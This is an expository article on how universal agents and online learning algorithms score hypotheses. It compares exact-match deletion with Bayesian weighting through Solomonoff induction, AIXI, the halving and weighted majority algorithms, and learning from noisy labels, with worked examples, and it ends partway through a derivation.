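# Exact-match and probabilistic scoring of hypotheses in universal agents

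## What it means to score a hypothesis against a history

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a learner that starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings and works out how they behave by testing a very large class of hypotheses against its experience. The model belongs to the theory of artificial intelligence, but it grew out of the philosophy of induction, the study of how anyone can reason from past observations to future ones. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method for predicting sequences of symbols, which takes into account every pattern that a computer program can generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent that also acts and collects rewards, which he called AIXI. No real computer can run AIXI, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it remains a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns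 from reward.

A universal agent needs a rule for comparing a hypothesis with its history of observations. It can discard a hypothesis after the first wrong prediction, or keep the hypothesis and adjust its weight according to the probability it assigned to each observation. The choice affects how fast the agent learns and how well it copes with noise, and limits what anyone can prove about the agent.

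### Histories and hypotheses

The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The record of all actions, observations and rewards so far is the *history*, written h. For a pure predictor, which takes no actions, the history is the string of observations.

A *deterministic hypothesis* specifies exactly one next observation and reward for each history and action. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, write it in two equivalent ways, either as a function from a history and an action to the next observation and reward, or as a function ν(o, r | h, a) that equals 1 if o and r are that observation and reward and 0 otherwise. A *stochastic hypothesis* is a function of the second form whose values can lie anywhere in [0,1], provided they sum to 1 for each history and action, so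 a deterministic hypothesis is a special case of a stochastic one.

The score of a hypothesis ν on a history h is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observation and reward that occurred. This product, ν(h), is the *likelihood* of the history. It leaves out the agent's own actions, because a hypothesis only has to predict what follows from them. Under a deterministic hypothesis, the likelihood stays at 1 until a prediction is wrong, then drops to 0 permanently.

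### Bayes' rule with zeros and ones

Suppose each hypothesis ν starts with a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. Bayes' rule gives its weight after the history h:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

The sum runs over every hypothesis ν′ in the class. *Probabilistic scoring* means updating by this rule. If every hypothesis is deterministic, the numerator is w(ν) when ν has reproduced the history and 0 when it has not, and the denominator is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have reproduced it. *Exact-match scoring* is this special case of Bayes' rule, which removes the hypotheses that failed and scales up the weights of the rest until they sum to 1.

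Exact matching never changes the ratio between the weights of two surviving hypotheses. If one started with five times the weight of another, it still has five times the weight after a million observations, so any preference between them comes from the prior. Deletion is permanent because later updates only multiply the weights, and a weight of zero stays zero. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls a hypothesis with posterior weight 0 "refuted" and notes that one with prior weight 0 is refuted from the beginning.

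Suppose a predictor starts with two deterministic hypotheses and one probabilistic one: "always 1", with prior weight 0.5; "repeat 1101 for ever", with 0.1; and a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 3/4, with 0.4. It then sees 1101. The likelihoods of this history are 0, 1 and (3/4)³ · (1/4) = 27/256, or about 0.105. Multiplying by the priors gives 0, 0.1 and about 0.042, and dividing by their sum gives posterior weights of 0, about 0.70 and about 0.30. If the next symbol is 0, the weight of "repeat 1101 for ever" also falls to 0, and the coin's weight rises to 1.

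| History | Always 1 | Repeat 1101 | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 11010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The repeating hypothesis's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.64 at the third symbol, mostly because that symbol eliminates its heaviest competitor. Two symbols later, the repeating hypothesis is eliminated too, because it predicted a 1 and the symbol was a 0. The coin now has all the weight, although it gave that 0 a probability of only 1/4. Without the coin in the class, the denominator in Bayes' rule would be 0, and the predictor would have no hypotheses left.

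Perhaps the source was repeating 1101 and a faulty sensor flipped the fifth symbol. Exact matching cannot allow for that, but a stochastic hypothesis can, such as "repeat 1101, with each symbol flipped with probability 0.1". If this hypothesis replaces the exact repeating one, with the same prior of 0.1, it still holds about 0.38 of the weight after 11010, against the coin's 0.62. If the next three symbols follow the pattern (1, 0, 1), it leads again with about 0.76. The noisy version gains weight more slowly at first than the exact one, because it gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.9 instead of 1.

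### What to do with the survivors

Scoring determines which hypotheses remain and how much weight each gets, but not what the agent does with them. Writers on induction have often confused the two questions. The oldest dispute in the subject is about how to use the remaining hypotheses. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) contrast Epicurus, who held that one should never disregard a theory consistent with the observations, with William of Ockham, who advised keeping only the simplest consistent theory. Both would discard any theory inconsistent with the observations.

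Sunehag and Hutter define an agent using two separate functions. A "hypothesis-generating function" turns the history into a set of hypotheses, and a "decision function" turns that set into an action. One can change either function without changing the other.

An agent can use the surviving hypotheses in four common ways. One is to average their predictions by weight. In the example, this gives a probability of about 0.93 that a 1 follows 1101. *Three Approaches to Probability Model Selection* (2013) treats averaging as the full Bayesian procedure, but dismisses it as impractical and uses the single most probable hypothesis instead.

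Another way to follow a single hypothesis is to work down a list. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, describes a predictor that keeps an ordered list of deterministic hypotheses, crosses off each one that fails, and predicts with whichever is now at the top. It gives that hypothesis's next symbol a probability of 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, where i counts the trials the hypothesis has spent at the top. Keeping the probability below 1 matters under logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. With a probability of 1, the first failure would make the loss infinite. If the true sequence is on the list, only finitely many others precede it, so it eventually reaches the top and the losses go to 0.

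The agent can also draw one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights. *Privacy for Free* (2015) proves that an estimate from one such draw converges on the truth if and only if the posterior does, so, at least for estimation, choosing at random does no harm in the long run.

The agent can also be an optimist and act on whichever hypothesis gives the highest expected reward. Suppose that after 1101 it can either take a sure reward of 0.2 or bet on the next symbol being 0, for a reward of 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The bet's expected reward is 0 under the repeating hypothesis and 0.25 under the coin hypothesis. Agents that score these hypotheses identically can still choose differently. An agent that averages over them values the bet at about 0.07 and declines, as does one that follows the hypothesis with the most weight. One that samples a hypothesis accepts about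 30% of the time, and the optimist always accepts.

Any hypothesis still in the set can determine an optimist's action, however small its weight. A stochastic hypothesis may never reach a likelihood of exactly 0, so the optimist needs another criterion for removing it. In one of their constructions, Sunehag and Hutter exclude a hypothesis when its likelihood is less than a fraction z of the best likelihood in the class, with z between 0 and 1. This is a form of *threshold exclusion*, the deletion of a stochastic hypothesis once its likelihood or posterior weight falls below a set fraction of some reference value. With z = 0.2, the coin is excluded after 1101 because 0.105 is less than 0.2, and the optimist declines the bet. Under their definition, the agent recomputes the set from the whole class each time, so the coin returns once a 0 refutes the repeating hypothesis. If the agent had discarded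 the coin permanently, it would then have no hypotheses left.

### Whether the truth is in the class

A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Otherwise the hypothesis class is *misspecified*. Most theorems about universal agents assume realizability. Leike explicitly assumes that an unknown distribution from a known, countable class generates the data.

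An agent cannot tell from posterior weights whether its hypothesis class is misspecified. If the source in the example was a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6, the class was misspecified, but the 3/4 coin still has a posterior weight of 1 after 11010 because the weight only compares it with two hypotheses that did worse. The consequences of misspecification depend on the agent, and under exact matching every hypothesis can fail.

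A universal class always contains a deterministic hypothesis that fits the history perfectly. For any history, even a record of a thousand coin tosses, some program contains that record as a list and prints it out.

A program that just lists the history is useless for prediction, since another program prints the same list and then continues with the opposite symbol. Less contrived hypotheses have the same problem, as Sterkenburg shows with the sequence 010011000. It continues with a 1 if the lengths of its blocks of zeros and ones go 1, 2, 3, and with a 0 if they go 1, 2, 4. Finite data always fit infinitely many patterns, so in a universal class an exact match is very weak evidence, and the choice among matching hypotheses depends mostly on the prior. Solomonoff's prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program that lists a long history gets very little weight.

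A universal class may be misspecified if the true environment is not computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think the class of all computable probability distributions covers essentially any natural environment one could conceive of, and they appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical calculation. Sterkenburg objects that the thesis concerns what people and machines can calculate and does not constrain what nature can do. A coin's bias can be any real number between 0 and 1, and no program computes most of those numbers. The objection seems right, so computability is still an assumption, though a generous one.

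### Mixture, semimeasure and dominance

The weighted average of all the hypotheses is itself a probability assignment, the *mixture*, usually written ξ:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here x is any finite string of observations. Predicting with ξ after a history is equivalent to updating each weight by Bayes' rule and then averaging the predictions using the new weights. AIXI is the agent that follows the best policy for such a mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also uses this definition.

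When the hypotheses are programs, some of them will stop producing output. A program might print 1101 and then run forever without printing anything more. It gives 1101 the value 1, but gives 0 to both 11010 and 11011. A *semimeasure* allows this loss of value. It is a function with ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), where a probability measure would have equalities.

These programs run on a *monotone universal machine*, which reads its input bits in one direction, cannot change its output once written, may keep reading forever, and can simulate every other monotone machine. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) use it to prove that we get the same class of priors whether we sum over the programs that match a string or mix over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

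One distribution Q *dominates* another, P, if there is a constant c > 0 such that

Q(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every finite string x.

A mixture dominates each member ν, with the member's prior weight w(ν) as the constant, because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Taking logarithms shows that, over a history of any length, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of ν by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits. In the example, this bound is about 1.3 bits for the coin and 3.3 bits for the repeating hypothesis.

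A hypothesis can easily fail to dominate another. A fair coin does not dominate the 3/4 coin, since on a run of t ones the ratio of their probabilities is (2/3)ᵗ, which shrinks towards 0. A deterministic hypothesis used alone does worse, because it gives probability 0 to every history except the one it predicts. Whether removing hypotheses is a good idea also depends on dominance. If every hypothesis in the class dominates the true environment, Sunehag and Hutter see no need to remove any, and say that doing so would only weaken the guarantees. They remove hypotheses when they assume instead that the true environment is in the class.

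### Two kinds of asymptotic optimality

For an agent that acts, good prediction is not enough, since it may predict perfectly what follows from its own habits and never find out what it is missing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, therefore define success in terms of reward. Let V(π, μ, h) be the *value* of policy π in environment μ after history h: the future rewards, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(μ, h) be the highest value any policy could reach from there, and let hₜ be the agent's history at step t. The policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, for every μ in the class,

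V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap vanishes on average over time:

(1/n) · Σₜ₌₁ⁿ [V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)] → 0 as n → ∞.

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. In stochastic environments, the limits must hold with probability 1.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best that is possible from the history it has reached, so neither guarantees good results. An agent that walks into a trap on its first move can still qualify, because the optimal policy would do just as badly from inside the trap, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes explicit.

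Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, given a computable discount function. Their proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is the same up to that point, but a long enough run of "down" afterwards unlocks a reward of 1 on every later "down". The agent never makes that run, so it sees the same history in both environments. Both hypotheses therefore keep a likelihood of 1 forever, and no scoring rule can separate them.

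Their theorem covers policies that fix one action for each history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later constructed an agent that explores at random and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. They proved that this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

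## Finite pools of predictors: the halving and weighted majority algorithms

The effect of a scoring rule is easiest to measure when there are finitely many hypotheses and the agent only predicts. Suppose that N predictors each answer yes or no in every round. A master algorithm combines their answers into its own prediction, and then the true outcome is revealed. The master algorithm needs no information about how the predictors work. It is designed to make few mistakes, or at least not many more than the best predictor in the pool.

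### Learning by enumeration

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a model of how a learner could acquire a language from examples. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a learner that receives examples forever and names a hypothesis after each one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct hypothesis, and it does not need to know that it has succeeded. Researchers still use the model, for example in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

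The simplest such learner works by *enumeration*. Like the list-keeping predictor that Sterkenburg describes, it goes down a fixed list of hypotheses and always names the first one that agrees with all the data so far. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* credits Gold with showing that this method can identify any class of computable functions that a program can list.

The method works only if the data can contradict every false hypothesis listed before the true one. Gold also considered learners that see only strings belonging to the language. If the first language on the list contains every possible string, no example can contradict it, so the learner keeps guessing that language forever. Predictors that answer yes or no avoid this problem because every outcome contradicts one of the two answers.

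An enumerating learner can predict by giving the answer of its current hypothesis. Each mistake refutes that hypothesis, so if the correct one is i-th on the list, the learner makes at most i − 1 mistakes. It can make that many, for example with a pool of 1,024 predictors in which the last is always right and each of the others errs only once, the k-th in round k. The learner then makes 1,023 mistakes in a row, although the other 1,023 predictors are right in each of those rounds.

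### The halving algorithm

The *halving algorithm* also deletes each predictor at its first mistake, but it predicts whatever the majority of the remaining predictors predict. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, note that Barzdin and Freivalds studied this type of scheme in the 1970s.

Suppose one predictor is perfect. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the survivors gave the wrong answer, so it deletes at least half of them. After M mistakes, at most N/2ᴹ predictors remain. The perfect predictor is always one of them, so N/2ᴹ ≥ 1, and therefore

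M ≤ log₂ N.

With 1,024 predictors, the halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes. In the example above it makes at most one, in the round when only two predictors remain and they disagree. Enumeration and halving score the predictors identically, so the difference in mistakes comes entirely from how they use the predictors not yet eliminated.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes for every pool of 1,024 predictors. If the pool contains one predictor for each possible sequence of ten binary answers, every outcome can be the opposite of the algorithm's prediction, and one of the predictors will still have been right all ten times.

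The method extends to an infinite list of predictors if the votes have unequal weights. Suppose the i-th predictor has weight 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights sum to 1. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, while the perfect predictor keeps all of its weight, so the algorithm makes at most log₂(i(i+1)) mistakes if the i-th predictor is perfect. If the thousandth predictor is the perfect one, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, while enumeration can make up to 999. A program cannot add up infinitely many weights, but Littlestone and Warmuth give a version that uses a finite, growing part of the list and has a bound one mistake higher.

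### What noise does to deletion

All of these bounds assume a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor has a 5% chance of reporting the wrong outcome in each round, so that even the best predictor appears to err at that rate. It survives 100 rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and is more likely than not to be eliminated within 14. If the other predictors appear to err at least as often, the halving algorithm eventually eliminates them all and can no longer make a prediction.

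A wrong sensor reading does damage even before the pool is empty, because the halving algorithm then deletes the predictors that were right and keeps the ones that were wrong.

One obvious repair is to restore the whole pool whenever it runs out. Let m be the number of mistakes the best predictor makes. Each cycle ends only when every predictor has erred at least once since the last restart, so there are at most m restarts. The algorithm makes at most log₂ N + 1 mistakes in each completed cycle, where the extra one comes from the round in which the last survivors all fail together, and at most log₂ N in the unfinished final cycle. With N = 1,024 and m = 5, the total is at most 5 × 11 + 10 = 65. This bound is finite, but it multiplies m by log₂ N because each mistake by the best predictor can force the algorithm to learn everything again.

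### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth avoid the multiplication by never deleting a predictor. In their *weighted majority algorithm*, every predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm predicts the answer with more total weight. When this prediction is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each predictor that erred by a fixed factor β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. With β = 0, this is the halving algorithm. With β = 1/2, a predictor that has erred in five such rounds still has a weight of 1/32.

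The proof follows the total weight W, as the proof for halving followed the number of survivors. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the predictors that gave the wrong answer hold at least half of W. Their share shrinks by the factor β and the rest stays as it was, so the new total is at most (1 + β)/2 times the old one. The total starts at N, so after M mistakes it is at most

N · ((1 + β)/2)ᴹ.

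The best predictor makes m mistakes, so its weight alone is at least βᵐ. The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, which gives

βᵐ ≤ N · ((1 + β)/2)ᴹ.

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives the bound:

M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

The bound is now the sum of a term for the size of the pool and a term for the mistakes of the best predictor. For N = 1,024, m = 5 and β = 1/2, it is about 36, compared with 65 for halving with restarts. If several predictors, k in all, make at most m mistakes each, N/k replaces N and the bound falls further.

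As β goes to 0, the denominator goes to ln 2. If m = 0, the bound then becomes log₂ N, the halving bound. If the best predictor errs even once, the ln(1/β) term makes the bound grow without limit. The table gives the largest number of mistakes that the formula allows for a pool of 1,024 predictors.

| β | m = 0 | m = 5 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halving) | 10 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.01 | 10 | 43 | 347 |
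| 0.1 | 11 | 30 | 204 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 135 | 145 | 237 |

With noise at 5%, the best predictor makes about 5 mistakes in 100 rounds and about 50 in 1,000. A small β is better in the short run because it quickly reduces the weight of bad predictors. Over a longer run, it reduces the best predictor's weight too much for errors that were only noise. With β close to 1, the algorithm learns slowly, so the last row starts high.

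The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary chooses. It says nothing about where the outcomes come from and does not require any predictor to be correct, so misspecification does not invalidate it. If every predictor in the pool is bad, though, m is large and so is the bound. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that for sufficiently varied pools of functions, no deterministic algorithm can beat weighted majority by more than a constant factor. (They have a variant that keeps every weight above a floor, for pools whose best member changes over time.)

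The factor multiplying m stays above 2 for every choice of β, and no deterministic vote can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose one predictor always says yes, another always says no, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The algorithm errs in every round, while the better predictor errs in at most half of them. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid this limitation with a randomized version, which picks a predictor with probability proportional to its weight and gives that predictor's answer. An adversary that fixes the outcome before the draw cannot be sure of causing a mistake, and the algorithm's expected rate of mistakes in the long run can be made arbitrarily close to the best predictor's.

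### Weighted majority as Bayesian updating

Multiplying by β may look like an arbitrary penalty, but it is Bayes' rule for a particular kind of stochastic hypothesis. Turn each predictor into a hypothesis that gives probability 1 − η to the predictor's answer and η to the opposite one, with η below 1/2. If the predictor has erred m times in T rounds, the likelihood of the history is

ηᵐ (1 − η)ᵀ⁻ᵐ = (1 − η)ᵀ · (η/(1 − η))ᵐ.

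The factor (1 − η)ᵀ is the same for every predictor and cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the weights. Each mistake a predictor makes then multiplies its weight by η/(1 − η), which is β. An assumed error rate of 1/3 therefore gives β = 1/2, a rate of 5% gives β = 1/19, and a rate of zero gives β = 0, which is exact matching. Bayes' rule penalizes mistaken predictors after every round, even when the combined prediction was right, but Littlestone and Warmuth note that their mistake bounds hold for that version too.

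A Bayesian mixture can also output a probability instead of a yes or no, and logarithmic loss is then the natural measure. The dominance bound from the previous section shows that the mixture's total loss, in natural logarithms, exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w), whatever produced the history. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9. For example, if the best predictor errs in 50 of 1,000 rounds and η = 0.05, the corresponding hypothesis has a total loss of about 198.5 and the mixture's is at most 205.4, about 3.5% more.

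As in the weighted majority bound, the size of the pool enters this bound only once, through ln N. But here the best hypothesis's loss is added without being multiplied by 2 or more, because a mixture can spread probability over several outcomes instead of picking one, as a vote must. Sterkenburg calls the excess loss over the best possible predictor the *regret*, and treats it as a more reasonable target than the loss itself when the source is random. Even a predictor that knew a coin's true probabilities would incur some loss at every toss.

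The bound also covers deterministic hypotheses. As long as such a hypothesis matches every observation, its loss is 0 and the mixture's total loss is at most ln(1/w). After one mismatch, the hypothesis's loss and the bound both become infinite, as the mistake bound does at β = 0.

### Learning from noisy labels

A learner may instead have to choose one rule from a pool and rely on it afterwards. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a customs official who has to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and so learns which are smugglers. The official then picks one of N rules, which should be wrong about at most a fraction ε of travellers. Since the training sample might be unrepresentative, the official accepts a probability δ of picking a worse rule.

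If the searches are reliable and one of the rules is correct, exact matching works well. The official can take any rule that agrees with m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) random examples. A rule with an error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm) = δ/N. There are fewer than N such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every example is below δ. With N = 1,024, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 100 examples are enough.

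Now suppose some searches miss a hidden stash, and others turn up contraband planted on an innocent traveller. One wrong label can leave no rule that agrees with all the examples. Angluin and Laird model such errors by flipping each label independently with probability η, below 1/2. They then choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

To see why this works, consider a rule whose true error is d. It disagrees with an example if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

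d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule disagrees at the rate η. Every rule with an error above ε disagrees at a rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher, so noise narrows the gap between good and bad rules but does not close it. The learner needs enough examples to see the gap through random variation. If it knows only that η is at most some η_b below 1/2, a sufficient number is

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η_b))².

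In the customs example, with η_b = 0.05, the formula gives 2,623 examples instead of 100. Most of the increase is not due to noise, since the formula still gives 2,125 when η_b is 0. The ε² in the formula makes the bound looser than necessary. Laird later replaced ε² with ε, and *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalizes his result beyond finite pools. Under these sharper bounds, noise multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)², up to logarithmic terms, which is about 1.2 for 5% noise and 100 for 45%.

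The learner does not need to know η_b in advance. Angluin and Laird estimate it from the lowest disagreement rate in the pool, starting with a guess of 1/4 and raising it to 3/8, 7/16 and so on until the data support it.

Keeping the rule with the fewest disagreements is also a form of probabilistic scoring. If all rules start with equal weight and each label flips with the same probability below 1/2, that rule has the highest posterior weight. The official follows it alone instead of taking a vote.

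Whether the method works depends on the noise, and Angluin and Laird give a small example in which it fails. There are two kinds of item, a and b, and the correct rule labels both "positive". Items of kind a appear 10% of the time and have their labels flipped with probability 0.6. Items of kind b appear 90% of the time and have their labels flipped with probability 0.48. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that labels only b "positive" disagrees with 47.2%, so with enough data the method picks the wrong rule. If an adversary may choose the bad examples, then for a very wide range of hypothesis classes no learner can reach an error of ε when the share of bad examples is ε or more. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, nevertheless describes independent label noise as a common paradigm in experimental machine learning,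 and it seems a fair first model of careless labelling.

### What deletion buys

When a perfect predictor exists, halving guarantees at most 10 mistakes in a pool of 1,024, and weighted majority with β = 1/2 guarantees at most 24. This looks like a good reason to delete. But most of the advantage comes from comparing halving with a rather lenient β. With β = 0.01, weighted majority has the same limit of 10, and if the best predictor turns out to make five mistakes, the limit rises to 43 instead of disappearing. So the better constant is worth little to a voting algorithm unless it can be quite certain that one of its predictors is perfect. (An agent that acts on its most optimistic hypothesis has other reasons to delete, since low weight alone does not limit that hypothesis's influence.)

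The stronger argument for deleting predictors is that it saves computation. An algorithm can stop running predictors once it deletes them, while weighted majority has to keep running all 1,024, including those with almost no weight left.

The difference is larger when the pool is too big to list. For example, the pool might contain every rule of the form "positive if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present", with any choice of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ such rules, but it is easy to find one that fits reliable data by requiring every feature that all the positive examples share. If any rule in the pool fits, this one does. With noisy data, the corresponding task is to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Angluin and Laird prove that deciding whether some rule has at most a given number of disagreements is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves this problem efficiently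 in every case.

Angluin and Laird also give an efficient method for learning from noisy examples that works for a larger class that includes these rules. It tests each component of a rule separately and leaves out those that conflict with too many positive examples. The resulting rule may not have the fewest disagreements, but with high probability its error is below ε.

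## Solomonoff induction: matching programs and mixing probabilities

The halving algorithm fails under noise because every predictor in its pool eventually makes a mistake and is deleted. Solomonoff induction can apply the same rule to a pool of all computer programs, deleting each at its first mismatch, and still learn the odds of a biased coin. In a second definition, due to Leonid Levin, the hypotheses assign probabilities and lose weight gradually. The two definitions produce exactly the same class of predictors because a program can keep reading random input while it prints. One stochastic hypothesis therefore corresponds to a large family of deterministic programs, and deleting members of the family has the same effect as lowering the hypothesis's weight.

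### Solomonoff's prior

Take a monotone universal machine U and fill its input tape with random bits, one fair coin flip for each. *Solomonoff's prior* M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x. As a sum over programs, it is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs that make U print x, with or without further output. Any string of input bits counts as a program, although most of them do nothing useful. A program is minimal if it no longer prints x once it loses its last bit. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains that this condition prevents double counting. If U prints x after reading 0110, it does so on every tape that starts with 0110, and together those tapes have probability 2⁻⁴.

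Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same formula from exact matching. They suppose that some deterministic program of at most L bits governs the world, and give all 2^L strings of length L the same prior weight. The likelihood of x is 1 under a program that prints it and 0 under any other, so the weighted sum of the likelihoods is the fraction of L-bit strings that print x. A program that prints x and needs only m bits appears 2^(L−m) times among these strings, once for each way of filling the unused bits, so it contributes 2^(−m) to the fraction. M(x) is the limit of this fraction as L grows.

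The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the weight of programs matching x that belongs to those printing a 1 next. Some programs that match x print nothing more, and exact matching eliminates them when the next bit arrives. M(x0) + M(x1) is therefore less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure.

Solomonoff prefers to rescale the probabilities of a string's two continuations so that they add up to the probability of the string itself, because this gives a smaller bound on the prediction error. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the rescaled version is never smaller than M, so it dominates everything that M dominates.

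### Levin's mixture

Levin's definition starts from a list ν₁, ν₂, … of semimeasures and takes their weighted sum:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x).

The list contains every *lower semicomputable* semimeasure. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate each of its values from below by printing a rising sequence of fractions that converges to it. M is lower semicomputable because a program can run all possible inputs to U in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever another minimal program prints x. The running total approaches M(x), but we can never tell from it how much is still missing.

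The weights wᵢ must be positive, lower semicomputable and sum to at most 1. A common choice is 2^(−K(i)), where K(i), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of i, is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints i. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell where it ends without a separate end marker. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines Solomonoff's prior as this mixture, without reference to coin flips.

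Solomonoff induction mixes all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which Levin showed how to list, with some repetitions. No program can list exactly the computable probability measures, those whose values a program can calculate to any accuracy, because it would have to recognize which candidates go on producing output forever. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that the larger class has the further advantage of containing its own mixture. He also proves that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, so a predictor that is universal in this sense cannot be computable.

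### Counting inputs for a biased coin

The coin from the first section, which gives 1 with probability 3/4, shows how deletion can imitate Bayes' rule. Suppose a machine reads two input bits for each symbol it prints. It prints 0 if the bits are 00, and 1 if they are 01, 10 or 11. If the input bits are fair coin flips, the output has the same distribution as tosses of the 3/4 coin.

Four output symbols take eight input bits, so there are 256 possible inputs. Three of the four two-bit inputs print a 1 and the other prints a 0, so 3 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 27 of the 256 inputs print 1101. The fraction 27/256 is exactly the likelihood of 1101 under the coin model. Each eight-bit input is a deterministic hypothesis that either matches all four symbols or fails.

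A larger machine can contain this coin machine and two machines with fixed outputs. It reads a short code from the tape, then runs the corresponding machine. The code 0 runs "always 1", 11 runs "repeat 1101 forever", and 10 runs the coin machine. The two fixed-output machines ignore the rest of the tape. The table counts how many of the 1,024 ten-bit tapes still produce output that matches the history.

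| History | Always 1 (code 0) | Repeat 1101 (code 11) | Coin (code 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 1 | 512 | 256 | 192 |
| 11 | 512 | 256 | 144 |
| 110 | 0 | 256 | 36 |
| 1101 | 0 | 256 | 27 |

The count in the coin's column is multiplied by 3/4 at each 1 and by 1/4 at the 0. These are the coin's probabilities for those symbols, so deleting tapes changes the coin machine's weight by exactly the factor in Bayes' rule. After 1101, the coin machine has 27 of the 283 surviving tapes, or about 9.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

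If the next symbol is a 0, all 256 tapes of the repeating machine fail. The coin machine reads two more bits, so each of its 27 tapes has four continuations, one of which prints the 0, and the machine keeps a quarter of its weight. A machine can lose part of its weight only if it reads further input, because a machine that ignores further input has all its weight on a single output.

The same method works for probabilities that are not multiples of 1/4. To print a 1 with probability 1/3, a machine can read its input as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, stop as soon as the digits determine whether the number is below 1/3, and print a 1 if it is. This takes two bits on average. A machine for the faulty sensor of the first section can produce the pattern 1101 and use its input to decide which symbols to flip. Exact matching then deletes only the tapes that put the flips in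 the wrong places, whereas in the first section it deleted the repeating hypothesis because of one bad reading.

### From programs to a mixture, line by line

Wood and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior is a Levin mixture. They use a universal machine U built like the small one above, but with a list T₁, T₂, … of all monotone machines. Each machine Tᵢ has a code I(i), and no code is the beginning of another. If the input is I(i) followed by p, U prints whatever Tᵢ prints on p. On any other input, U prints nothing.

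The proof starts from the definition of M as a sum over minimal programs q that make U print x:

M(x) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Every such q is a code followed by an input, and it splits in only one way, because no code is the beginning of another. The sum over q therefore becomes a sum over machines and, for each machine Tᵢ, a sum over the minimal inputs p that make it print x. The length of q is the length of the code plus the length of the input:

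M(x) = Σᵢ Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(I(i)) − ℓ(p)).

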